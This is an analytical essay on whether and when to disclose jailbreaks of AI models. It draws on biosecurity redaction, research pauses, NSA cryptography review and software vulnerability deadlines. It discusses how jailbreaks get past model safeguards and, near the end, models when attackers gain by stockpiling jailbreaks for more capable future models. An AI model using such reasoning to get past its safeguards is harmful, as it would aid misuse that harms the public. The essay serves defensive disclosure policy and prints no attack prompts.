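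Several things had made redaction easier than it was for bird flu. The scientists had proposed it, and they could remove the sequence, a single item, without spoiling the warning. Relatively few laboratories needed the sequence urgently, and a system for sending the bacteria to vetted laboratories already existed. Casadevall and his colleagues, who had all been NSABB members during the bird flu dispute, supported the redaction but wanted to know who would count as a responsible scientist, how the data would survive for later generations and whether the secrecy had an end date. They were not aware that federal export officials had formally reviewed the decision, and they knew of no earlier case in which a life-science journal had redacted a paper for security reasons.

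### The journals choose openness

Most of the papers that caused worry have been published in full. NSABB reviewed the 1918 flu research in 2005 and advised communicating it openly. In 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a Canadian team's account of making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. A committee at the journal had first judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Journal editors had once seemed more willing to withhold details. On 15 February 2003, in Denver, a group of 32 editors announced guidelines for papers that could help someone make biological weapons. According to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, they urged journals to remove information that was dangerous to the public, but to include enough detail for other scientists to verify the results. The details needed for verification are often the dangerous ones, as they were in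 the bird flu papers.

Philip Campbell, the editor-in-chief of Nature, had belonged to that group. In 2012 he and his fellow editors decided that, as a general policy, the journal would neither redact key findings nor send them only to selected readers. He explained to the National Academies in 2016 that redaction hinders peer review and later research. He thought that a field would become less reliable if nobody could test its results, and that young scientists might avoid a field in which they could not be sure of publishing their work and getting credit for it. His practical objections were much the same as the questions from Geneva. Someone has to hold the data, choose the criteria for access and apply them, and it is hard to see how the details would stay secret once they had gone to a university or a public health laboratory.

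Nature had continued to receive worrying papers. Campbell counted six from 2015 and 2016 that had needed a technical risk assessment, and the journal had rejected none of them because of the risk. This could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that the editors' bar for rejection is very high, but six papers are too few to tell. Other journals have had even less practice. In a 2011 survey, only 7.7% of the 155 journals that responded had a written policy on dual-use research, and none of the 127 chief editors in a 2012 survey reported ever refusing a paper on biosecurity grounds.

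Michael Imperiale and David Relman, two of the former NSABB members who had supported the toxin redaction, argued that a temporary delay can be worthwhile even though nobody can fully control information. They thought that slowing its spread would discourage some attackers and delay others. Relman proposed giving the details first to selected researchers, who would use the time to reduce the danger before the details became public. NSABB's 2012 draft report had similarly allowed for delaying publication until countermeasures were widely available. Other experts at the National Academies' workshop wanted to put more effort into countermeasures and less into secrecy, and noted that other countries now fund and publish such research too.

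The argument for delay is strongest when publication would make an existing danger much easier to exploit. In *Making Security Viral*, Mackelprang, Adamala and colleagues criticise the journal Nature Protocols for publishing a step-by-step guide to constructing the COVID-19 virus in early 2021, when most of the world had no access to vaccines. They recommend that three to five security experts review any such guide, because experts often disagree about biological threats, and that journals consider delaying publication until better vaccines or treatments are available. Meanwhile, specialists could rely on the shorter methods sections in published papers and contact one another directly. Similarly, someone who finds a jailbreak could describe the class of technique immediately and publish the prompts later, though a skilled attacker may need only the description.

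### Redacting a jailbreak

Redaction should be easier for jailbreaks than it was for bird flu in one important way, because fewer people need the details. Public health laboratories in many countries could have used the H5N1 details, so any access list would have been long and hard to police. Access to a jailbreak could be limited to the developers whose models are vulnerable, someone to replicate the result and perhaps a specialist to judge the harmful answers. Not all of them would need every detail. A chemist doesn't need to see the prompt to judge whether the weapon instructions it produced would work, and the engineers repairing a classifier may not need the most dangerous parts of the answer.

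A promise to make details "available to qualified researchers" cannot be fulfilled until a named person or organisation agrees to keep them, which was the problem with H5N1. The developer is the obvious candidate because it needs the prompts anyway, but it may prefer that outsiders never see evidence against its product. A finder who hopes to build a reputation on the discovery has an incentive to reveal the details. Keim's independent third party would avoid both problems, provided that it could keep the details secret. Whoever keeps them also needs written rules on who can see what, preferably before anyone asks for access.

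The end date for withholding needs just as much care. The Journal of Infectious Diseases tied the release of the toxin sequence to a future antitoxin, even though an existing one already worked. The condition for releasing a jailbreak could, for example, be that the developer has fixed the flaw and an independent tester has confirmed the fix. But developers can be slow, so there should also be a date by which whoever holds the details must release them or publicly justify a further delay. They should not release harmful answers, or prompts that work on an open-weight model, just because a deadline has passed, since a fix does not make either safe.

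Even a well-designed system would probably keep a jailbreak secret for less time than a laboratory protocol. An attacker with a leaked H5N1 protocol would still need a suitable laboratory, the right materials and a good deal of skill. A jailbreak prompt may fit in a text message, and the recipient can try it at once. Other people may also find the same trick independently. The experts in Geneva thought that knowledgeable scientists could fill the gaps in the bird flu papers, but few scientists have that knowledge, whereas anyone with an account can experiment on a chatbot. A developer that receives a redacted jailbreak should therefore start on the fix immediately and assume that somebody else may already have the prompt.

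## What did pauses on research and publication achieve?

A pause comes earlier than redaction, which hides part of a result that somebody already has. In a pause, people agree, or their government orders them, to stop doing, publishing or funding a kind of work until something changes. Biologists and governments have tried this several times since 1974, mostly for fear of accidents with dangerous organisms. Cryptographers, who design and break codes, had a dispute closer to the one over jailbreaks, because the knowledge itself was the danger. The record mostly supports the common claim that pauses work when few groups can do the work and a clear condition ends them, although a clear condition does little good if the people who have to meet it are in no hurry.

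### Five pauses in biology

| Pause | Who called it | What it covered | What would end it | What changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists agreed on safety levels, which became US guidelines in 1976 |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | About 40 flu researchers | Experiments that could help the virus spread between mammals | At first, 60 days; later, national safety rules | WHO issued safety guidance and the US wrote a funding review |
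| US funding pause, 2014–17 | The White House | New federal money for making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A new federal policy | The government commissioned a risk study and set up the P3CO review |
| US suspensions, 2025 onwards | President Trump | Federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" | A replacement policy, then guidance and a review body | The policy arrived in July 2026 |
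| Mirror life, 2024 onwards | 38 scientists | Attempts to create mirror-image bacteria | Strong evidence that they would be safe | Some researchers gave up the goal |

The usual example of a successful pause is from 1974. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered bacteria could escape and make people ill. Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off an experiment with a virus that caused tumours in animals. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, or that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. Other gene-splicing could continue.

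Laboratories seem to have complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Over four days they agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Some of these would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so participants agreed on how to do the experiments safely but said little about what to publish. Berg doubted that this approach would work in every field. He argued in 2008 that scientists at public institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

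Flu researchers tried something similar in January 2012, during the dispute over redacting the two H5N1 papers. Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues announced a 60-day halt so that they could explain the work and governments could review its safety. The pause lasted a year. The researchers then declared it over for countries that had settled their safety rules, but told those with US funding to wait for the American rules, which came a month later. Both papers had been published in full during the pause, so for about half of it anyone could read the methods while the laboratories that had agreed to the halt were still not doing the research.

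The H5N1 pause also left open whether anyone should do such experiments at all, and the question returned in 2014. That summer federal laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed CDC staff to live anthrax. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. This affected about 20 projects, but NIH soon let several continue, including work on MERS, which had no vaccine. The funding pause ended in December 2017 with the P3CO framework, a permanent review process, which the H5N1 pause had not produced. The process was opaque, however. The government later approved new bird flu experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and the public found out from Science in 2019.

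The suspensions that began in 2025 have been broader. News reports that summer said about 40 projects had been suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis researchers routinely study drug resistance, and making a microbe resistant to treatment is one of the outcomes the rules are meant to prevent. But tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so a long halt to this research also does harm.

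Everyone knew that each of the two US funding pauses would end when the government finished a new policy. But officials had to finish the policy, and the delay held up scientists' work rather than their own. The first pause lasted more than three years, and the second has lasted about 19 months so far. At Asilomar, the people who had stopped work were also writing the rules, so they had a strong reason to finish.

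The campaign against mirror life aims to prevent something that nobody can do yet. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread widely through people, animals and plants. They asked scientists not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

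Few laboratories have the necessary skills, and the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so stopping now gives up little. Deciding which research to stop is harder. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for producing them would also help researchers make a mirror bacterium. The campaign has probably changed some research plans, but it won't really be tested until someone is able to make a mirror bacterium.

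### Cryptography and the NSA

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency accepted that the pair had used no secret material but regarded their technique as classified anyway. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid so that he could stay out of trouble, but its staff would not tell him.

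In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that it and its authors could be prosecuted under arms export law over an upcoming conference on cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee found Meyer had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university couldn't go to jail in his place. The conference went ahead that October. Hellman presented his students' work to protect them from a possible court case, while they stood beside him on the stage.

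Other officials used patent law. When George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or risk two years in prison. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them in 1978. Disputes over export rules lasted longer. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials restricting academic talks at open meetings inside the United States, on the theory that telling a foreigner in the audience counted as an export.

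The NSA's new director, Bobby Inman, could do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers to cooperate. He seems to have tried to get a law first, but Congress did not want one. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

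They proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, but could ignore the outcome. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

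By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It had security concerns about two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography unusually well because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject, while government reviewers in most fields might not understand theirs. Even so, the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field.

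The field did grow, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade before it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The NSA had meanwhile found stronger ways to influence the field through research funding and national encryption standards, though these could fail too. It approved a grant to Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, one of the most important encryption systems. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat.

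Voluntary review probably delayed very little, because it took place at the same time as the journals' own review. Only two of the 46 papers were worrying, which suggests that most of the research was harmless, although an author with a dangerous result could have chosen not to submit it. Inman later thought he had worried about the wrong thing. Foreign governments adopted the new encryption more slowly than he had expected, while poor security at American companies let thieves take parts of the design for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that, with hindsight, he would have asked how quickly researchers could provide encryption good enough to protect companies as well as the government. If he had got the law he wanted in the 1970s, it might have delayed that encryption.

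### The AI companies' pause in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand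 quantum computers. The NSA had already urged a faster move to those standards on 2 December.

The statement does not mention a pause. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been holding off since October, so the request must predate the December headlines. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company complied. He reports that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

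The NSA is considering going further than a pause by requiring people in the AI industry to get security clearances before doing sensitive cryptography research and to show the agency any important code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these requirements would be formal rules or who would enforce them. According to one source, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

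Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published the best-known case against slowing down. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so they have less reason to trust it if experts stop trying. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her with approval, which would be inconsistent if both have in fact stopped their research.

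OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this work and "who sees what when". That position has some merit. Spies can't steal a discovery that nobody has made, and an attack on widely used encryption could do enormous damage before everyone had replaced it. A pause would only need to last until the most important systems had moved to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027.

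But nobody has said publicly that this is the condition, or named any other. The pause has already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one source, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could allow someone who won't report the next discovery to make it first. It also stops the companies from finding other weaknesses. Keeping the methods secret while the world replaces vulnerable systems therefore seems much easier to defend than stopping the search.

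### Would a pause work for jailbreaks?

Asilomar and the early years of cryptography review both depended on a small field whose members knew one another. By contrast, nobody could list everyone who might look for a jailbreak. A moratorium on looking would mostly stop the people willing to obey it, such as academics, government testers and the developers' own staff. Criminals would keep looking, and developers would learn less about the jailbreaks they need to defend against.

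Far fewer groups may be able to find universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models. But this is a weak reason to pause, because nobody knows who else is trying. The AI companies could pause their cryptography research because it relied on models that outsiders did not have, whereas the public can buy access to the models that jailbreaks target.

Ending a general moratorium would be just as difficult. A pause until models were safe from jailbreaks might never end, since Anthropic doubts that any model can be made fully jailbreak-proof. The proposed ban on mirror bacteria could also be permanent, but it would prevent little useful work. Some AI researchers have asked colleagues to stop writing routine jailbreak papers, though mainly because they think readers learn little from them.

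A pause on publishing the details of one jailbreak is far more practical, because a verified fix can end it. But the developer would be responsible for the fix, as officials were for the new biology rules they were slow to write, while the finder and the public would have to wait. A deadline would shift some of the burden of delay back to the developer.

Voluntary review could also work on a small scale. Researchers write far more than 100 jailbreak papers a year, too many for a body like the NSA's to read closely. But few describe a universal jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon, and authors could send only those papers to a technically competent reviewer. The reviewer would have to answer quickly, give reasons, and publish a list of subjects that cause concern, so that researchers aren't left, as Hellman was, trying to avoid topics that officials refuse to name.

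Developers can pause too. Only a handful of companies run the leading models, and each knows exactly what it would have to repair before resuming. A company that learns of a serious jailbreak could switch off the affected abilities, or delay its next release, until it has a working fix. Customers would lose those abilities or wait longer for the release, but the pause would apply to the only party that can end it by fixing the problem.

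## Does publishing a jailbreak help attackers more than defenders?

Withholding a jailbreak makes sense only if the details would help attackers more than defenders. Software security researchers have debated a similar question for decades, and many concluded that publishing a flaw usually helps defenders once the maker has had time to fix it. AI researchers borrowed that conclusion in 2019, during a dispute over a text generator that seems harmless today.

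### GPT-2 and the case for caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn two sentences about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news article. AI researchers normally shared their models, but OpenAI feared that people would use this one for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version. In May it released a version about three times as large and offered the two largest to selected partners who were working on countermeasures. It released the full model in November.

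*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes the reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2. Some people praised OpenAI's caution, while others accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the model but decided not to release it because he wanted to encourage responsible habits in the field. Two master's students at Brown University also replicated it, and published their version to show that an attacker could easily do the same.

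Both sides borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics replied that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought these arguments often made sense for software flaws but couldn't be assumed to hold for AI. They proposed a framework for working out, in each case, whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders.

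Publication does less harm if attackers would have found the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another anyway, or if they can't use it, for example because they lack the skill or equipment. The benefit depends on whether defenders can turn the knowledge into a fix. Publication helps them less if they already know about the problem, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is too expensive to get to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

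The attackers who gain most from published knowledge are capable enough to use it but not to discover it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the researcher publishes. Ready-made code extends it to people with almost no skill, as do exact jailbreak prompts. A discovery that only a handful of experts could have made helps even very capable groups.

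Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and nobody can patch people's trust in a familiar voice. This reason applies less to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product, which its developer can usually change. The history of software disclosure is therefore a better guide to jailbreaks than to the research they considered.

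### How software settled on deadlines

Software companies often preferred to keep flaws secret until they had a fix, which could take a very long time. Some people who found flaws lost patience and published everything, often including exploit code (a working program that uses the flaw to attack). They called this full disclosure. By 2000 the dispute had divided the security community for more than a decade, according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000).

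That October the CERT Coordination Center adopted a compromise (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the company had a fix. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It would not distribute exploit code, because in its experience attackers used such code to harm far more people than it helped. But it also thought that silence would fail, because people who found flaws and had no responsible way to publish them often felt they had to go public to force the company to act.

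Some critics thought 45 days was far too long. One of them, Alan Paller, told Government Technology that the delay "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who didn't need 45 days. He also admitted that CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. CERT/CC's policy still has a 45-day deadline.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Google (2015) extended that deadline to the rest of its security research, arguing that attackers invest considerably more than defenders in finding flaws. When Google finds one in a prominent product, advanced attackers often know about it already. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days to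 fix it, according to Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

Since July 2025, the team has also announced each flaw report within about a week of filing it. The notice names the product and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Someone who finds a jailbreak could do the same, which would inform the public and put pressure on the developer while keeping the prompts private.

A company that fixes its software on day 80 does so partly because it knows the finder will publish the flaw on day 90. Finders can therefore use the threat of publication to get much of the benefit of full disclosure without giving attackers the details before the flaw is fixed.

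### What attackers do with published flaws

On 29 November 2025, researcher Lachlan Davidson told Meta about a critical flaw in React, software that many websites use. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a website's server without logging in. CyberInsider reports that patches were out by 1 December. The flaw, which became known as React2Shell, was publicly disclosed on 3 December, and attacks began within hours. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attackers testing for the flaw at scale. Amazon's cloud security team identified several groups linked to China, according to Paganini (2025), in *AWS*.

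In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 attributes the attacks to published exploit code, which he says attackers used to target more than 50 organisations within hours. But Cloudflare and Amazon counted the hours from the disclosure of the flaw, not the release of exploit code. Skilled groups may have needed only the announcement and the patch, because they could compare the old software with the new to see what the developers changed. If so, withholding the exploit code would mostly have slowed down less skilled attackers.

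Despite the attacks, McKee favours publishing exploit code. He argues that well-funded attackers will write their own, and that defenders can use AI to turn a published exploit into rules for detecting attacks, sometimes within seconds. He accepts that publication also helps people who could never have written the code. Defenders benefit less when the code is junk, as much of it now is. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that his team at the security company VulnCheck most often rejects supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contain no exploit code. AI-written fakes are also common for prominent flaws.

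Attackers ignore most published flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws that were first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the number published in that period. Some of the 495 were older flaws, so this percentage only approximates the share of new flaws that attackers exploit. It fell from 2.7% in late 2023 because the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited. AI is responsible for much of the growth in published flaws. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the number published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

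These percentages are less reassuring than they look. A small share of a fast-growing total can still mean more attacks, and Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google found exploitations had grown by almost 100%. For exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. But attackers had begun using 23% of these flaws by the day of publication, so the announcement can't have alerted them.

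The average software flaw is also a poor comparison for a serious jailbreak. Most of the 100,000 flaws probably offer an attacker very little. A universal jailbreak for a leading model would work on a product that hundreds of millions of people can use, so it is much more like React2Shell than a bug in an obscure plug-in.

### Embargoes when AI finds the flaw

An embargo protects people only while few attackers know about the flaw. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked other maintainers whether that was still realistic. AI tools had flooded his projects with reports, and he was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever an AI had found. Stanley (2026) later added that the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks and that developers were pasting embargoed reports into public chatbots. He also said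 that handling reports openly would let more volunteers help with the fixes.

Tarreau (2026), who maintains open-source software, had mostly given up on embargoes. He wrote that they "now play against security" because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Instead, he releases fixes quickly and leaves unnecessary details out of the public notes. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that the developers of the Linux kernel and several widely used internet name servers seemed to agree.

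Dahlman (2026) replied that much depends on how the AI found the flaw. If someone found it by running a small model on a cheap desktop computer, many others could find it too, but if a company spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search, nobody else may find it for a while. He also thought that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, and that dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers without getting fixes out sooner. In the end, Stanley kept embargoes but urged his colleagues to use them only when necessary.

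The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidelines now require anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. But they forbid publicly sharing the code that triggers it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Attackers have the same tools. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned a large campaign using an exploit for a flaw that defenders didn't yet know about. Google believes AI helped to develop the exploit.

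Dahlman's distinction applies equally to jailbreaks, because keeping a jailbreak secret does little to delay attackers if it was easy to find. Even for an easily found jailbreak, there is little reason to publish the prompts. The Linux developers treat a bug as known and still withhold the code that exploits it, because many people who could run that code would never have found the bug.

### A pathogen, a software bug and a jailbreak

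A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. A jailbreak for such a model resembles a software bug in some ways and a dangerous pathogen in others.

| | Dangerous pathogen | Software bug | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Often years for a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible | Often days or weeks for a patch, then longer until everyone installs it | Potentially hours or days, with no work for users, though variants may still succeed |
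| Reach across products | Not tied to a product; can threaten whole populations | One product, or every product that shares the code | One model or several, including competitors' |
| Cost of use | A laboratory, materials and skill | Low with exploit code, if the target is unpatched | Very low for the prompt, but acting on the answer can be expensive |
| Chance of rediscovery | Low outside specialist laboratories | High, and rising with AI | High for weakly defended models, lower for the best-defended ones |

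The best argument for treating jailbreaks like software bugs is that developers can repair them quickly. A developer can add or adjust a classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and the change protects every copy of the model at once. However, the repair is often less complete than a good software patch, which removes the bug. A new classifier may catch the reported wording but miss a variant.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps fewer defenders than publishing a software flaw. Thousands of website owners had to hear about the React2Shell flaw because each had to install the patch. Chatbot users can't fix the chatbot themselves, and the few people who need the prompts can get them privately. Public warnings are still useful, because a hospital or a government may want to limit what it lets a vulnerable model do, but a warning doesn't need to include the prompts.

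Private reporting is less effective when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because a private report reaches only the companies it is sent to, while every developer can read a public post. Some people have proposed an AI clearinghouse that would pass reports to all the affected developers without revealing the jailbreak to attackers. Until one exists, whoever finds a jailbreak has to work out which other models are vulnerable and contact each company.

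The effort needed to use a jailbreak varies with the kind of harm. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, but in a cyberattack the model may be able to do much of the work itself, so an unskilled attacker can cause damage within a day of reading the prompt. Publishing a cyber jailbreak may therefore lead to harm sooner, even if a biological one could eventually do more.

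For a hosted model, publishing the prompts before a fix will usually help attackers more than defenders. Once the fix works, researchers can use the details to test it and to study the weakness, and attackers gain much less, provided competitors have fixed their models too.

### When no repair reaches every copy

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. A company that offers the model online can add its own classifiers, but these don't affect copies on private computers.

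Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. Many offices and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed, short of replacing the whole system. Each building would have had to do this separately, at its own expense. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the custom of his own field, where publishing a flaw normally leads to a fix.

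A published jailbreak for an open-weight model could remain useful for as long as anyone wants to use the model. But attackers may not need it, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing. This takes some technical skill, but many hobbyists can do it. If a version without safeguards is already circulating, another jailbreak gives attackers little extra help. The main danger then comes from the model's abilities, which should have been addressed before release.

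Publication does more harm when the model is very capable and its safeguards are unusually hard to remove, or when the same technique works on hosted models. In the second case, an attacker can practise on a private copy of the open-weight model, which no company monitors, and then try the result on a hosted one. A finder should check hosted models before assuming that publishing an open-weight jailbreak adds little risk. The details can still help developers design the next model, but the finder can share them privately.

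### Counting attacker-days

The decision to publish depends strongly on how many attackers already know the jailbreak, as a calculation with illustrative figures shows. An attacker-day is one day on which one attacker has a working jailbreak. If publication gives the jailbreak to 200 attackers and the developer, under heavy pressure, fixes the model in 5 days, the total is 1,000 attacker-days.

Now suppose that the finder reports the jailbreak privately, and that only 2 attackers know it already. Secrecy costs 2 attacker-days for each day the fix takes, so publishing does less harm only if the private fix would take more than 500 days. If 10 attackers know, the threshold falls to 100 days. In general, publishing does less harm when

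(attackers who already know) × (days to a private fix) > (attackers armed by publication) × (days to a public fix).

A 90-day deadline fits these numbers quite well. Even if the developer used all 90 days, secrecy would lead to 180 attacker-days if 2 attackers knew the jailbreak and 900 if 10 did, both fewer than under immediate publication. Immediate publication would lead to fewer attacker-days only if at least 12 attackers knew the jailbreak.

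But the number of attackers who know the jailbreak may grow. If 2 know it at the start and another finds it every ten days, the threshold falls from 500 days to about 120. A leak could reduce it much further. A long embargo is therefore riskier than the basic calculation suggests, particularly if the jailbreak was easy to find.

The sum also gives every attacker equal weight. The 2 who found the jailbreak themselves are probably more skilled than most of the 200 who read about it, so each day they can use it may be more dangerous. The sum also leaves out that a fix doesn't take back weapon instructions attackers have already obtained. For the worst kinds of harm, the number of attackers who get in at all may matter more than how long they have access.

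Publishing a jailbreak could lead to better defences. If outside researchers studied it and found a way to block the whole class of jailbreaks in every model, they could prevent far more than 1,000 attacker-days of misuse. But researchers can learn nearly as much from details published after the fix, so the possibility of better defences is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a fairly weak one for publishing before the fix.

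A jailbreak for an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely, whether or not it is published. If publication would give the technique to 200 attackers and secrecy would leave it with 2, secrecy looks better for as long as fewer than 200 attackers know it. But if most of the 200 would soon find the jailbreak themselves, or would retrain the model instead, the difference is small.

### Attackers who wait

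Attackers who know a jailbreak may also choose not to use it yet. Each use gives the developer a chance to notice and block it, and a later model may be able to do more for them. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when waiting would pay. Suppose that a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Suppose also that using it today is worth 1 unit to the attacker, and that the value grows by another unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes *τ* months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

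U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

This is highest when Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or when Δ = 0 if that number is negative. The post uses 4.3 months for *τ*, based on the research group METR's measurements of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks. The attacker then gains by waiting if the jailbreak's half-life is more than about three months. With a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait about 13 months, and can expect to gain almost twice as much as by using the jailbreak immediately.

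Real attackers may be less patient. The former Boko Haram fighters described using AI for whatever their commanders needed at the time. But the post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as governments and criminals do with software flaws. The post offers no direct evidence for this. The value of misuse might also level off as models improve, or grow faster than the formula assumes.

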